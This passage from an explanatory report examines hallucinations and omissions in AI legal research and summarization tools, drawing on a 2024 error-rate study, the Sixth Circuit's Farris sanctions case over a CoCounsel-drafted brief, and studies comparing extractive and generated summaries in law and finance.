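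Exact wording can also make an irrelevant source easier to recognise. Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, and relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. A lawyer would have seen the wrong term in a copied definition, but not in a smoothly written answer about the moral wrong doctrine.

### Newer tools and *United States v. Farris*

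The error rates in the 2024 study are too old to describe current products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. LexisNexis also released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the researchers had tested the first. With that release, it promised that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations, but did not promise perfect answers.

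Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but a legal technology blog cited by LLRX reports that the companies have not published their data. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes a fair objection to the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool. The two products differ considerably. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, but granted it after they published their first results. When they tested it, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

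The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates can't be used to predict how often a tool will mislead a lawyer in everyday work. But some answers were misleading even though they linked to a genuine source.

The problem continued after the 2024 products. *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, concerns a court-appointed lawyer appealing a client's sentence for drug trafficking. His office uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and he worked on the draft for six hours before filing it. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

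They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources the brief cited, although all the sources were real. Software that compared each quotation with its source would have caught all three. The judges also found two errors that such a check could not catch:

- The brief claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leadership role in *United States v. Washington*. The court had upheld it.
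- The brief cited *United States v. Anthony*, in which the court did vacate a longer sentence of this kind, as support for the claim that the client had not led anyone. The defendant in *Anthony* had admitted directing others, and the court ruled in his favour because of how the guidelines count participants.

The second error could occur even in a brief made of exact quotations. A lawyer could copy the line in which the court vacated the longer sentence, omit the reason, and imply that the case supported the client. An extraction tool given the whole opinion might select the same line if asked for cases in which a defendant had won.

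The lawyer accepted responsibility for the errors. The Sixth Circuit said that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because the brief still contained false quotations and misleading arguments. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The court also had to appoint a new lawyer and restart the briefing, which delayed the client's appeal. One case can't establish CoCounsel's error rate, and the lawyer admitted that he had not properly checked its draft.

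### Evidence on summaries of rulings and company reports

Research tools look for authorities, whereas a summarizer condenses a document the user has already chosen. Evidence on legal summaries is less direct. *ARC* found a bias towards the beginning and end of long Canadian cases, which could lead summaries to omit an exception or a dissent in the middle of a ruling. But this finding does not show how often summaries omit these, or how often a lawyer gives the wrong advice as a result.

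The contract experiments by Huang and colleagues measured how many relevant clauses an extract kept, but not whether lawyers reached the right conclusion from those clauses. An extract can exactly copy a relevant clause that limits liability but omit a definition elsewhere in the contract that removes most of the clause's effect.

For finance, *Hunt Instead of Wait* measured invented content in findings that models produced from company filings, but the models were exploring data, not summarizing a report for investors. Alessa and colleagues' experiments on tone did not cover earnings calls. Even a moderate change of tone could matter to an investor, for example if a summary turned "we expect demand to weaken" into a neutral remark about demand.

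Kuwahara and colleagues made the closest comparison between extraction and free generation in law and finance. Their calibrated extracts of earnings calls met the coverage target more reliably than directly prompted summaries but were much longer. They did not count wrong numbers or changes of tone, and no investor made a decision based on the results.

Magesh and colleagues did not test an extraction tool, so their study can't show whether copying would have produced fewer misleading answers than the three products. *Farris* has no such comparison either. The argument that copying would help lawyers therefore rests on individual errors that a copying rule would prevent. Clinicians' ratings have tested line selection for hospital guidelines, but no comparable trial has confirmed that copying helps lawyers.

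### Which clinical findings carry over

Omissions are probably hard to notice in law and finance, as they are in medicine, because a reader has to know or reread the source to find one, whether it is a hospital record, a contract or a transcript. In the CARE trial, clinicians working without help found only about half of the omissions, and there is no obvious reason why a lawyer or analyst with the same amount of time would do much better. An opposing lawyer may find the omission, but usually only after the first lawyer has filed a brief or advised a client.

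The trade-off between completeness and length should apply here too. Extracts from confidentiality agreements already show it. How much longer an extract must be to be complete depends on the document. Confidentiality agreements have numbered clauses on separate subjects, so a tool can discard most of them, but a court opinion may follow one line of reasoning throughout.

The medical estimates of how much harm copying could prevent do not apply to law or finance. They depend on how often particular models invented and omitted facts in consultation notes and discharge summaries, and on how doctors graded the consequences. The 2024 legal study used different definitions and did not grade the consequences, so it can't be used to calculate an equivalent figure for law.

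Motives also differ. Doctors rarely write a patient's record to mislead the next reader, while a company may want investors to see its results in the best light. If investors rely on extraction tools, the company could put "record revenue" in a short sentence that is easy to copy, and explain the patent sale twenty pages later in a sentence that makes little sense on its own. The full document would be accurate and complete, but the tool would produce a half-truth.
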